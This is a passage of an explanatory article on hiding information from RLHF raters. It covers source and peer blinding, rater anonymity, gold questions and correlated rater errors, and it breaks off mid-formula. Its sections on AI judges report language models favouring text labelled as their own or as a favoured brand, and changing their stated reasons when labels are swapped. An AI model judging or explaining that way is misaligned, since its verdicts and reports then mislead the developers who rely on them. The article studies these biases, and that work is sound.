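# Blinding raters and hiding coordination cues in human feedback for AI training

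## What is hidden from whom when people rate AI answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or helpfulness. The judgments come from raters, also called annotators or labellers, most of whom are paid. Information that raters see while judging, such as the name of the model that wrote an answer or a colleague's vote, may sway them. Blinding means withholding such information. Scientific journals and election authorities practised it long before AI developers did, and much of the evidence on whether it works comes from settings like theirs.

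### From a rater's choice to a trained model

To collect training data, developers have a language model produce two answers to the same prompt and a rater mark the better one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters usually use a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for answer A to a strong preference for answer B, with a tie in the middle. Developers then commonly keep only a record of which answer won. AI companies often buy the comparisons from outside vendors, so the raters may well work for a different company from the one that trains the model. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Language models can now make the comparisons too, and academic studies find their preferences about as useful for training as human ones, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories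 still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Where several raters judge the same pair, someone has to combine their votes, by majority or in some other way. The results then train a reward model, a second AI model that gives every answer a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the raters' choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

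Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty here is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the unexpected choice changes the scores more.

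In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model using the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Neither method uses the rater's reason for choosing an answer, and a choice made after careful reading is recorded in the same form as a random click.

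### Bias, low effort and coordination

Organisers hide information to guard against three faults, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Bias is a consistent preference in one direction, and it can be sincere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Lambert adds that length, formatting and flattery also win votes without improving the answer.

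Some raters don't read the answers they rate, and this is common enough that projects have to drop a good part of their raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed more than 350 raters who had failed several checks. It asked for written reasons on 28% of the judgments and looked for pasted text and for reasons that seemed to be AI-written. Inconsistent ratings alone, though, are weak evidence of low effort. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. With only ten people, the estimate is rough, but it suggests that many pairs are close calls even for one person.

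Raters coordinate when their reports match for a reason other than each rater having judged the answer. They may have agreed on a vote in a chat group. Raters who have never met can also coordinate by relying on a coordination cue, something they can all see, such as which answer is longer or which is on the left. A chatbot's opinion can serve the same purpose, because it is easy to get and likely to resemble what other raters get. Peer prediction, which pays raters based on how their reports relate to those of other raters, can give them a motive to look for such shortcuts. A rater who picks the longer answer because everyone else will is coordinating, but leaves the same record as a biased rater who sincerely likes long answers.

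### What organisers hide

| Concealment | What the organiser hides | From whom | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source blinding | Which model or person wrote an answer | Raters | Bias |
| Peer blinding | Other raters' identities, their ratings, or both | Raters | Coordination |
| Rater anonymity | Who the raters are | The rated party | Bias from fear or favour |
| Gold questions | Which tasks have a known answer | Raters | Low effort |
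| Unprovable votes | Any proof of how someone voted | Outsiders | Bought or forced votes |

The rated party is whoever gains or loses from the rating: the model in training, its developer, or a person whose work the raters judge.

Source blinding is routine in published comparisons of AI models. The raters in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) made 450 assessments of answers from three versions of a model. They knew which versions were being compared, but saw each answer only as A or B, and the organisers reshuffled the labels for every row so that raters could not learn which version a label stood for. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the same arrangement with three non-expert raters and 150 pairs. However, hiding the name leaves the style unchanged, and the text can still carry traces of its author. In *The Judge Is Not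 Impartial* (2026), eight language models judged medical answers, including their own, and favoured their own even with all names hidden. Showing the names on the same 200 questions weakened that preference by only about 8%. The result does not carry over directly to human raters, who have no answers of their own in the comparison.

In the classic case of peer blinding, recounted in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Francis Galton collected 784 independent guesses of an ox's weight at a farmers' fair, and their median was more accurate than the individual guesses. An annotation tool likewise collects independent judgments when it shows a rater the prompt and the two answers but nothing about colleagues' choices.

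*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video-generating models, only partly protects its raters' anonymity. Seven people cast 2,696 votes after signing in with their email addresses, which the organisers replaced with the codes A1 to A7 in the dataset. This hides the raters' identities from the developers of the six models, but not from the organisers. The paper also gives the raters' categories of affiliation and the number of votes each cast. With only seven raters, an insider might be able to guess some names from these details.

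Gold questions are test items with known answers, mixed in with ordinary tasks to check raters' work. Preference data rarely has known answers, so *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to pick comparisons where the right choice is highly certain. The check works only while raters cannot tell the test items from the rest, and raters who pool their knowledge may be able to identify them.

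The idea of a vote that nobody can prove comes from election design, where specialists call a system receipt-free if it leaves voters with nothing that would convince an outsider of how they voted. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that a vote buyer then cannot check that the seller voted as agreed, and a threatened voter can claim to have obeyed. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) ranks receipt-freeness as stronger than ballot secrecy but weaker than coercion-resistance. Ballot secrecy requires only that the system itself not reveal the vote. Coercion-resistance lets voters make their own choice even while they appear to cooperate with someone who is interfering. An ordinary annotation screen is not receipt-free, because a rater can photograph it.

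### Anonymity without independence

Raters are anonymous if their names are hidden, and independent if their judgments don't influence one another. Two raters who know each other's names but work in separate rooms are independent in this sense. Showing raters a running tally of nameless votes keeps them anonymous, but their judgments are no longer independent.

An average with no names attached may influence people even more than individual answers do. In the estimation experiments of *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, people followed their group substantially more when they saw a single average than when they saw a series of individual estimates. It is less clear whether such influence does harm. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reviews earlier experiments and finds conflicting results, with better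 estimates in some and herding in others. The risk is clearest when a group's initial estimates already lean the wrong way, because people then move towards the common values and the group appears to agree on a number far from the truth. These tasks all have a correct numerical answer, while a choice between two chatbot replies often has no right answer. The experiments therefore support the idea that the same mechanism operates in AI rating, but give little indication of how strong it is there.

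### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between raters, which developers often use to check the quality of ratings, can rise even as the majority's choices become less accurate. Suppose five raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time. If they judge independently, all five agree on about 17% of the pairs, the majority is right on 84%, and a unanimous verdict is wrong only 1.4% of the time. Now suppose that on a random 30% of the pairs, all five paste the question into the same chatbot and adopt its choice, and that the chatbot is also right 70% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time, but all five now agree on 42% of the pairs, the majority is right on only 80%, and a unanimous verdict is wrong 22% of the time.

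Effective sample size puts a number on the loss. Suppose each of $n$ raters makes errors of the same variance $v$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $r$. The average of their ratings then has an error variance of $\frac{v}{n}(1 + (n-1)r)$. With $m$ fully independent raters it would be $\frac{v}{m}$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

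In the chatbot example $r$ is exactly 0.3, so the five raters count as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent raters. Hiring more hardly helps. Twenty would count as about 3.0, and however many are hired, they can't count as more than $1/r$, or about 3.3.

Researchers have measured how correlated AI judges are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, where independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. On preference comparisons, which are closer to what RLHF raters do, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent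 ones. Repeated ratings from a single model add even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings.

Human raters are probably more independent than that, but the evidence is limited. Kohli estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, based on ten labels drawn at random from the pooled labels of 100 people per item. Drawing from a pool breaks any link between particular raters, so the estimate misses the effects of two raters copying each other or sharing an employer, and it may well overstate how independent raters are.

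According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and shared working conditions produce a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Those 1,000 raters would count as about 48 independent raters, but that figure depends on the assumed correlation.

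Their more important point is that the formula leaves out shared bias, which shifts the average rating, whereas correlation only reduces precision. Suppose that a fifth of all ratings come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more soothing answer. A pair that would have split 50 to 50 now splits 53 to 47, and the Bradley-Terry scores, which should have been equal, end up 0.12 apart. This happens even if every rater works in isolation, so peer blinding can restore precision lost through contact between raters but cannot remove a bias they already shared.

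### What the raters are for

Whether raters should work separately also depends on why developers want their ratings. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles raters can play and argues that developers seldom make clear which one they intend. Coyne focuses on how to select raters, instruct them, check their work and combine their votes, but the roles also have consequences for blinding.

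In the role Coyne calls extension, raters try to judge as the system's designers would. The main example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against prospective raters, and the researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The chat room is acceptable for this purpose because hearing the designers' rulings helps raters judge as the designers would. But if raters settle difficult cases among themselves, they may converge on a misreading.

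Raters who serve as evidence tell the designers something the designers don't know. If it is a matter of fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, keeping the raters separate is very useful. The case for counting votes on facts goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and all vote independently. Coyne classes the raters in a 2022 paper by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as evidence. Anthropic let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and appealed to the wisdom of the crowd, but it also kept a channel on the workplace chat service Slack for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks this diluted the raters' judgments with the designers' own, though perhaps unavoidably. Raters can also be evidence of what a community thinks. Separation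 helps there too, because people who confer before a poll no longer show what the population thought. But high agreement is no longer a sign of quality, because a good sample of a divided community will also be divided.

In the last role, raters serve as an authority. They form what Coyne describes as a "mini-legislature", a representative group whose decisions bind the developer because of who the raters are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Legislators debate, so this role allows contact between raters but not pressure from the developer. Coyne considers it inconsistent to claim such authority for raters while choosing them for their agreement with the designers.

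Coyne advises matching raters' role to the question and running separate pipelines for different kinds of question. Applied to blinding, this would mean that raters check a drug dose alone but can ask the designers about tone. Raters could debate whether a model should take sides in a political controversy, where Coyne favours the authority role, and then vote in secret.

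## Does hiding who wrote an answer change how it is rated?

Experimenters test source blinding by showing different raters the same text with no label, the true author, or a false author, so any change in ratings is due to the label. Most of these experiments compare "human" with "AI" labels, but when developers collect training data, both answers usually come from AI models. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a source label can sway raters, but weaker evidence of how much a model's name would.

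### Human and AI labels

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) and a GPT-4 version of each. Queneau's book retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. 556 people each judged five pairs (2,780 responses), choosing the version that better matched the intended style. Without authorship labels, they chose the AI version 55.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.1% to 58.5%). They chose it 47.8% of the time with true labels (44.6% to 51.0%) and 61.5% with the labels swapped (58.4% to 64.6%).

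An organiser normally decides whether to show true labels or none, and this changed the result by 7.5 points, enough to turn a modest lead for the AI text into a near tie. If all the raters' choices had been between the same two answers, the Bradley-Terry scores would have put the AI text 0.21 ahead without labels and 0.09 behind with true ones. The paper's headline figure of 13.7 points is the gap between swapped and true labels.

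Some of the effect may come from respect for a famous author, because the human label named Queneau and his translator while the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin also tried the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found much the same bias, but they tested these labels only on AI judges.

An earlier experiment found an effect about twice as large. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgments from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers compared human and AI versions of encyclopedia paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. True labels raised the share who chose the human text by 15 to 16 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative increase of "over 30%". The table shows how often raters chose the AI text in both experiments.

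| Raters and task | No label | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| People, rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| People, news summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| People, persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| 13 AI models, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

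Literary style has no right answer, so it's hard to call these shifts errors. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) chose a task where raters could be wrong. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope. Each person saw either no labels or the same label on every comment: human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance.

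Fallacious comments scored 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with the AI label, but 3.35 with the human label and 3.37 with the "human with AI assistance" label. Sound comments averaged 3.84, with similar scores under every label. The human label shrank the gap between sound and fallacious comments from about 1.4 points to 0.5. The AI label changed scores little compared with no label, so people in this task seem to have raised their scores for humans rather than lowered them for AI.

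Raters may use labels to save effort. In the fallacy experiment, people who saw either of the two labels that put the human first finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 for everyone else. In the Queneau experiment, people took about 90 seconds to reach a verdict with labels and 116 seconds without them. An organiser who removes labels will probably have to pay for more reading time.

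Labels seem to matter less when raters can easily check the answer. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The AI version was chosen by 12 of the 31 people who saw true labels and 6 of the 33 who saw it labeled as human. These samples are small, but a forbidden letter is easy to spot, while even experts often disagree about which comments contain fallacies. If this explains why labels mattered less in this exercise, source blinding is most useful for answers that raters struggle to check.

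### AI judges

Labels can sway language models more than they sway human raters. The 13 models that Haverals and Martin tested chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels (46.5% to 52.3%), 29.8% with true labels (27.1% to 32.4%) and 64.1% with swapped labels (61.3% to 66.8%). All 13 showed a larger bias than the human average.

The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. When shown the true labels on a passage in Cockney dialect, one judge praised the human version's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". When the labels were swapped, another judge called the same version "nearly incomprehensible". Asking an AI judge to explain its choice is therefore a poor way to check for this bias. In a larger test with 14 models, swapping the labels reversed the judge's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons.

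In the fallacy experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar scores under every label. They judged logic instead of taste, and they rated one comment at a time, whereas the literary judges saw a human label and an AI label side by side. Either difference, or the choice of models, could explain the conflicting results.

The name of a real AI product can strongly affect how AI judges rate a text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write ten short blog posts each and then judge all thirty. Posts labelled "Claude" did better whichever model had written them, and posts labelled "Gemini" did worse. Claude picked its own posts as best 60% of the time when they were labelled correctly, but only 18% of the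 time when they were labelled "Gemini". Swapping names shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted ratings of particular qualities, such as coherence, by at most 12. The experiment covered only ten blog titles and three older models, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

A model that rates text higher under its own name could be favouring itself or relying on the name's reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a shared list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, then all ten judged the sets. The models wrote no prose, so the judges had no writing style to recognise.

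Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores, but some models had picked better sets, which other judges also scored highly. The researchers adjusted for each set's quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, indistinguishable from zero.

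They then labelled sets of similar quality as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, regardless of who had really picked the set. The labels named no model, so reputation cannot explain the shift. In a repeat with 90 research proposals, the bias was less uniform. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

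The result is also relevant to the medical judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which favoured their own answers even with all names hidden. Better answers or uneven strictness may explain some of that preference. But those judges were reading prose, and may also have favoured a style like their own.

### Can raters guess the source?

AI judges can be very good at recognising an author from style alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a single text and asked which model had written it, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but its accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight developers. The models usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude, so a judge biased towards Claude might favour Kimi K3 as well. However, these models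 were asked directly who wrote the text, and a judge that is only rating quality may not recognise the author.

People seem to be much worse at telling who wrote an answer, though the evidence is thin. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters suspected AI authorship far more often in AI-written advice than in human advice, but they still suspected it in about one in five human comments. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), people noticed 57% of the time when the underlying model had changed, but recognised only 38% of the time when it had not. They still rated the newer model as more accurate, so they apparently noticed a difference in quality without knowing which model they were using.

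Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess the source of each text and comparing their accuracy with chance, which is 50% when there are two possible sources. Zhu and colleagues did this with their unlabelled texts. Raters guessed right about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, but 56.9% of the time for news summaries. The paper concludes that people could not tell human and AI texts apart. That seems wrong for the summaries, because random guessing would very rarely produce a figure that high over 1,800 guesses. The AI summaries were longer, averaging 44 words compared with 36 for the human ones, which may have helped raters identify them.

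A rough calculation shows how much bias could get through. Let $L$ be the full effect of a label compared with perfect blinding, and let $g$ be the share of raters who guess correctly. If raters act on their guess as strongly as they would on a printed label, a share $g$ shifts towards the human text and the other $1-g$ shifts away from it. The net shift is

$$gL - (1-g)L = (2g-1)L$$

For the summaries, $g$ is 0.569, so about 14% of the label's effect remains after blinding. The other 86% is the measured difference between labelled and unlabelled summaries, 15.8 points. The label's full effect, $L$, is therefore about 18 points, of which about 2.5 remain after blinding. The true remainder is probably smaller, since people are likely to trust their own guess less than a label.

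Raters who aren't told the source may still guess it, and their guesses can affect their ratings. Someone who dislikes AI writing may mark down a human text that looks like AI. If raters guess at chance, these shifts cancel out on average, but they still make individual ratings noisier.

Guessing the source correctly more often than chance doesn't prove that raters are biased, because they may recognise the source and ignore it. Together, the raters who were best at identifying the human summaries still preferred the AI ones 55% of the time. A rater may also decide that an answer is excellent and then guess that the strongest model wrote it, in which case the guess didn't influence the rating. Asking raters what gave the source away would help separate these cases, as would showing swapped labels to one group.

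It is safer to ask raters who they think wrote each answer after all the ratings are in. Zhu and colleagues asked raters to guess before giving their preference, so even those who saw no labels were thinking about authorship. With AI judges, researchers can ask in a separate session. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), which examines brand bias in AI search, replaced the names on product pages and separately asked the models which real brand each page belonged to.

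If raters can identify the source, an organiser can have one model rewrite all the answers in a uniform style, as Chae and colleagues did with their research proposals. This also makes a model's answers harder to pick out for anyone who wants that model to win. But rewriting changes what the raters judge. It is reasonable when the question is whether a research plan would work, but if the developer wants to know which answer has the better tone, rewriting removes the differences the raters are meant to compare.

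### Do the names of AI products sway people?

Few experiments seem to show people the same answers under the names of competing AI products. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), 117 people gave 1,392 ratings to texts from four models without seeing the models' names. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and knew which product wrote each one. Measuring the effect of the names would require ratings of the same answers with the names hidden and with them shown.

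In the closest experiment, reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated GPT-4o under one of two invented names, either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Before the debate, people had less faith in the Chinese chatbot's honesty and good intentions, though not in its competence. It still changed their opinions about as much as the American one did. A name can therefore affect how people feel about a system without affecting how they respond to its arguments. Preference ratings might change with the name, as trust did, or stay about the same, as persuasion did. A well-known product also has a reputation that an invented one lacks.

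### When the source is worth knowing

The case against blinding is that it hides a source's track record, which is evidence of whether its answer is right. Suppose two models recommend different drug doses and exactly one is right. Model A gets 90% of such questions right and model B 60%, while a rater who can't see the models' names picks the right dose 70% of the time. If all of these errors are independent and the rater picks B's answer, A's answer is still right 72% of the time. A rater who knew the names and track records would do better to choose A's answer.

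Experiments with swapped labels cannot refute this, because swapping breaks the link between the label and the quality of the text. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that their labels carried no useful information. The argument is strongest when the label is true, the sources differ in reliability on the kind of question being asked, and raters cannot check the answer themselves. Many people who ask a chatbot for medical advice are in that position.

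The case for showing raters who wrote an answer is much weaker in AI training. Often both answers come from the same model, so they would have the same label. When they come from different models, the developer knows which model wrote each answer and can take the models' track records into account afterwards, but cannot easily remove the effect of reputation from the raters' choices. The reward model also usually receives only the text, so if raters favour a model because of its name, the reward model may learn to reward that model's phrasing, even in answers that are wrong. Showing the label would also make a ranking of models circular, since raters would be relying on the reputation that the ranking is supposed to test.

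## Does hiding raters from one another make their ratings more reliable?

Peer blinding can hide other raters' names or their ratings, and one may matter more than the other. Most experiments on these two forms of blinding come from scientific peer review, where experts score papers or grant proposals. The rest come from websites, estimation games and paid crowd work.

### Hiding names

Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, tested the effect of hiding reviewers' names, but not their reviews, from one another at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Each paper usually had three or four reviewers, who assessed it separately, then read one another's reviews and discussed the paper on a typed forum. The organisers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to anonymous or named discussions. After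 withdrawals, 322 papers had anonymous discussions and 310 had named ones, with 289 reviewers in each arm.

Reviewers posted slightly more often when anonymous, averaging 0.53 posts per paper compared with 0.46, but the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The increase came from senior reviewers, who averaged 0.49 posts when anonymous and 0.40 under their own names. Junior reviewers posted about equally often in both arms (0.58 and 0.57), which does not fit the common argument that anonymity frees junior people to speak.

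To measure influence, the researchers checked whose score before the discussion was closest to the final decision. They used the 484 papers that had both senior reviewers (professors and professional researchers) and junior ones (students and postdocs). With names visible, the closest score came only from senior reviewers on 50% of the papers and only from junior reviewers on 25%, and the two groups tied on the rest. With names hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. The senior reviewers' lead shrank from 26 percentage points to 11 (p = 0.04).

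Part of that change may be unrelated to names, because senior reviewers held 63% of the reviewing assignments in the named arm and 60% in the anonymous one. If every decision had followed a randomly chosen reviewer, the senior lead would have been about 27 points with names and 20 without. That difference of about 7 points is nearly half of the measured change. The estimate is rough because it uses the assignments for all the papers, not just the 484.

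Some programme chairs feared that anonymous reviewers would be ruder. Rastogi and colleagues had a language model score the politeness of 1,125 posts from 1 to 5. The averages were nearly the same, at 3.73 when reviewers were anonymous and 3.71 when they were named.

In a survey, 12 of 167 respondents (7%) said they had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see one another's identities, though only one of the 12 said it had happened at UAI 2022. Only about a fifth of the people invited answered, so the 7% may not be typical. Some respondents described authors learning who their reviewers were, possibly through a friend on the panel, and pressing them for a good review. The same leak could happen in AI training if a rater passed colleagues' names to someone who wanted to buy votes. Some respondents also said that well-known researchers had revealed their identities in anonymous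 discussions to get their way, and hiding names on the screen does not prevent this.

The trial measured participation and influence, but not whether the decisions were correct. Acceptance rates were almost the same in both arms (36.0% and 36.7%). Senior reviewers may deserve their extra influence if they judge papers better. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) examined 52 published experiments on peer review, which also lacked a measure of a submission's true quality. It concluded that interventions often change how people take part but have little effect on their judgments.

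Names probably matter less to crowd workers who have never met than to researchers who may later need a colleague's support for a job or grant. They could matter a lot in an office where a team leader rates the same answers as the staff.

### Hiding ratings

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, tested the effect of visible ratings while keeping all names hidden. They recruited 277 medical school faculty to review 47 research proposals. After a reviewer scored a proposal from 1 to 8, the screen showed an invented range of scores from "other reviewers", set entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, almost always towards the invented scores and usually by one point. A control group saw only their own scores again and changed none of them in 30 reviews. By the paper's count, only two of six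 winning proposals would still have won with the revised scores, though the awards used the original ones.

Even with anonymity, some reviewers had more influence than others. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 25 points less often than others. Reviewers who keep their scores while others change theirs have more weight in the final average. Hiding names can stop reviewers from deferring to a famous colleague, but it does not make that colleague more open to other reviewers' opinions.

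The reviewers had good reason to reconsider their scores, because they believed that several experts disagreed with them and did not know that the scores they saw were fake. Changing a score was therefore not necessarily a mistake, and the experiment is better evidence that seeing other ratings easily influences reviewers than that it does harm. But showing ratings also lets anyone who can plant a false one influence the other reviewers.

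In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor planted votes on comments on a live news site. MIT News reports in *How online ratings affect your judgment* that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. A planted positive rating made the next viewer 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably, and it raised the final rating of such comments by 25% on average. Planted negative ratings led to more negative ratings, but also to enough positive ones to cancel them out. The positive effect appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, fun or general news.

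The effect in this experiment would probably be smaller among paid raters. Part of it came from higher turnout, since visitors to the site could choose whether to vote, whereas paid raters normally have to judge whatever they are shown.

Reviewers who can see one another's opinions do not always follow whoever speaks first. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) selected 1,544 seemingly borderline papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) whose reviewers disagreed. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion of 755 papers and the most critical one to open the other 789. The requests worked well enough to separate the two groups, with openers' initial scores averaging 4.03 in the first and 2.76 in the second on a six-point scale. If reviewers had followed the opener,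 papers with a favourable opener should have been accepted more often. Instead, 21% of them were accepted, compared with 25% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

The ICML trial changed who spoke first, but all the reviewers had already written their own reviews and could read the others'. It therefore provides little evidence about what would have happened if the ratings had stayed hidden. In both groups, the typical spread of scores on a paper fell from 1.1 points to 0.9, while the average score barely changed. Reviewers had also read the authors' replies by then, so contact with one another may not explain all of that convergence.

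### Better individuals, same average

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates after seeing either the average or all of the other answers. The estimates drew closer together, but the group did not become more accurate.

Other research seems to contradict this. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014), a response to Lorenz and colleagues, cites an earlier experiment in which people became more accurate after receiving statistics or arguments from others. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions and then saw one another's answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one round of feedback and to 9.8 after a second.

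Individuals can become more accurate while the group average stays exactly where it was, which may explain some of the conflict. For estimates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$ and a true value $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\theta)^2 = (\bar{x}-\theta)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the individuals. The right side adds the squared error of the group average to the spread of the estimates around it. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150. They are off by 25 on average, while the group average of 105 is off by 5. If each person then moves halfway towards 105, their average error falls to 12.5, but the group average is still 105.

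The value of seeing a colleague's rating therefore depends partly on how many raters judge each item. If a developer collects only one rating per item, letting the rater see someone else's could well improve it. Averaging several ratings already provides that benefit, and showing raters each other's ratings then mostly conceals how much they disagreed.

If raters move their numerical scores towards the average, the average stays the same, but if they switch their votes to the majority's choice, the majority grows. Suppose 60% of raters would choose answer A over answer B on their own, but 80% choose it after seeing a running tally. A wins either way, but the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores grows from 0.41 to 1.39. A reward model trained on those votes would learn a much stronger preference for A than the raters' independent choices support. The small change in average scores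 at ICML therefore doesn't show that visible votes would be harmless in preference data.

### When raters exchange reasons

Raters who see only each other's ratings can tell that they disagree but not why. Reading each other's reasons can help them notice something they missed, and in several experiments with crowd workers, exchanging reasons made labels more accurate.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) let workers discuss their disagreements but hid a good deal from them. Workers first classified texts alone. The software then put them into groups of three, with exactly one dissenter for each disputed text, and they discussed it in two rounds under pseudonyms. Each worker then chose a final label or marked the case as "irresolvable", and could not see the others' revised answers until the next stage. Workers with few disputes to discuss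 had to do extra classification tasks, so they could not save work by giving whatever answer others were likely to give. The results supported earlier findings that discussion can improve accuracy.

*Cicero* (2018) compares live discussion with a system in which workers exchange arguments only once. On a difficult language task, discussion raised individual workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the one-shot exchange, but it cost more. On another task with more than two possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. By voting, three independent workers who were each right 66.7% of the time would reach at most about 81%, even if no two ever made the same mistake. *Cicero* also trained workers to recognise and write good arguments, so discussion in an ordinary chat room might do much worse.

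Discussion can beat a vote because it lets a correct minority win, but it also lets a mistaken minority win. Suppose three raters are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent. When they split two to one, let $a$ be the chance that a correct dissenter persuades the other two, and $b$ the chance that a mistaken dissenter does. If unanimous groups never change their minds, discussion is more accurate than majority voting when

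$$a \cdot 3p(1-p)^2 > b \cdot 3p^2(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

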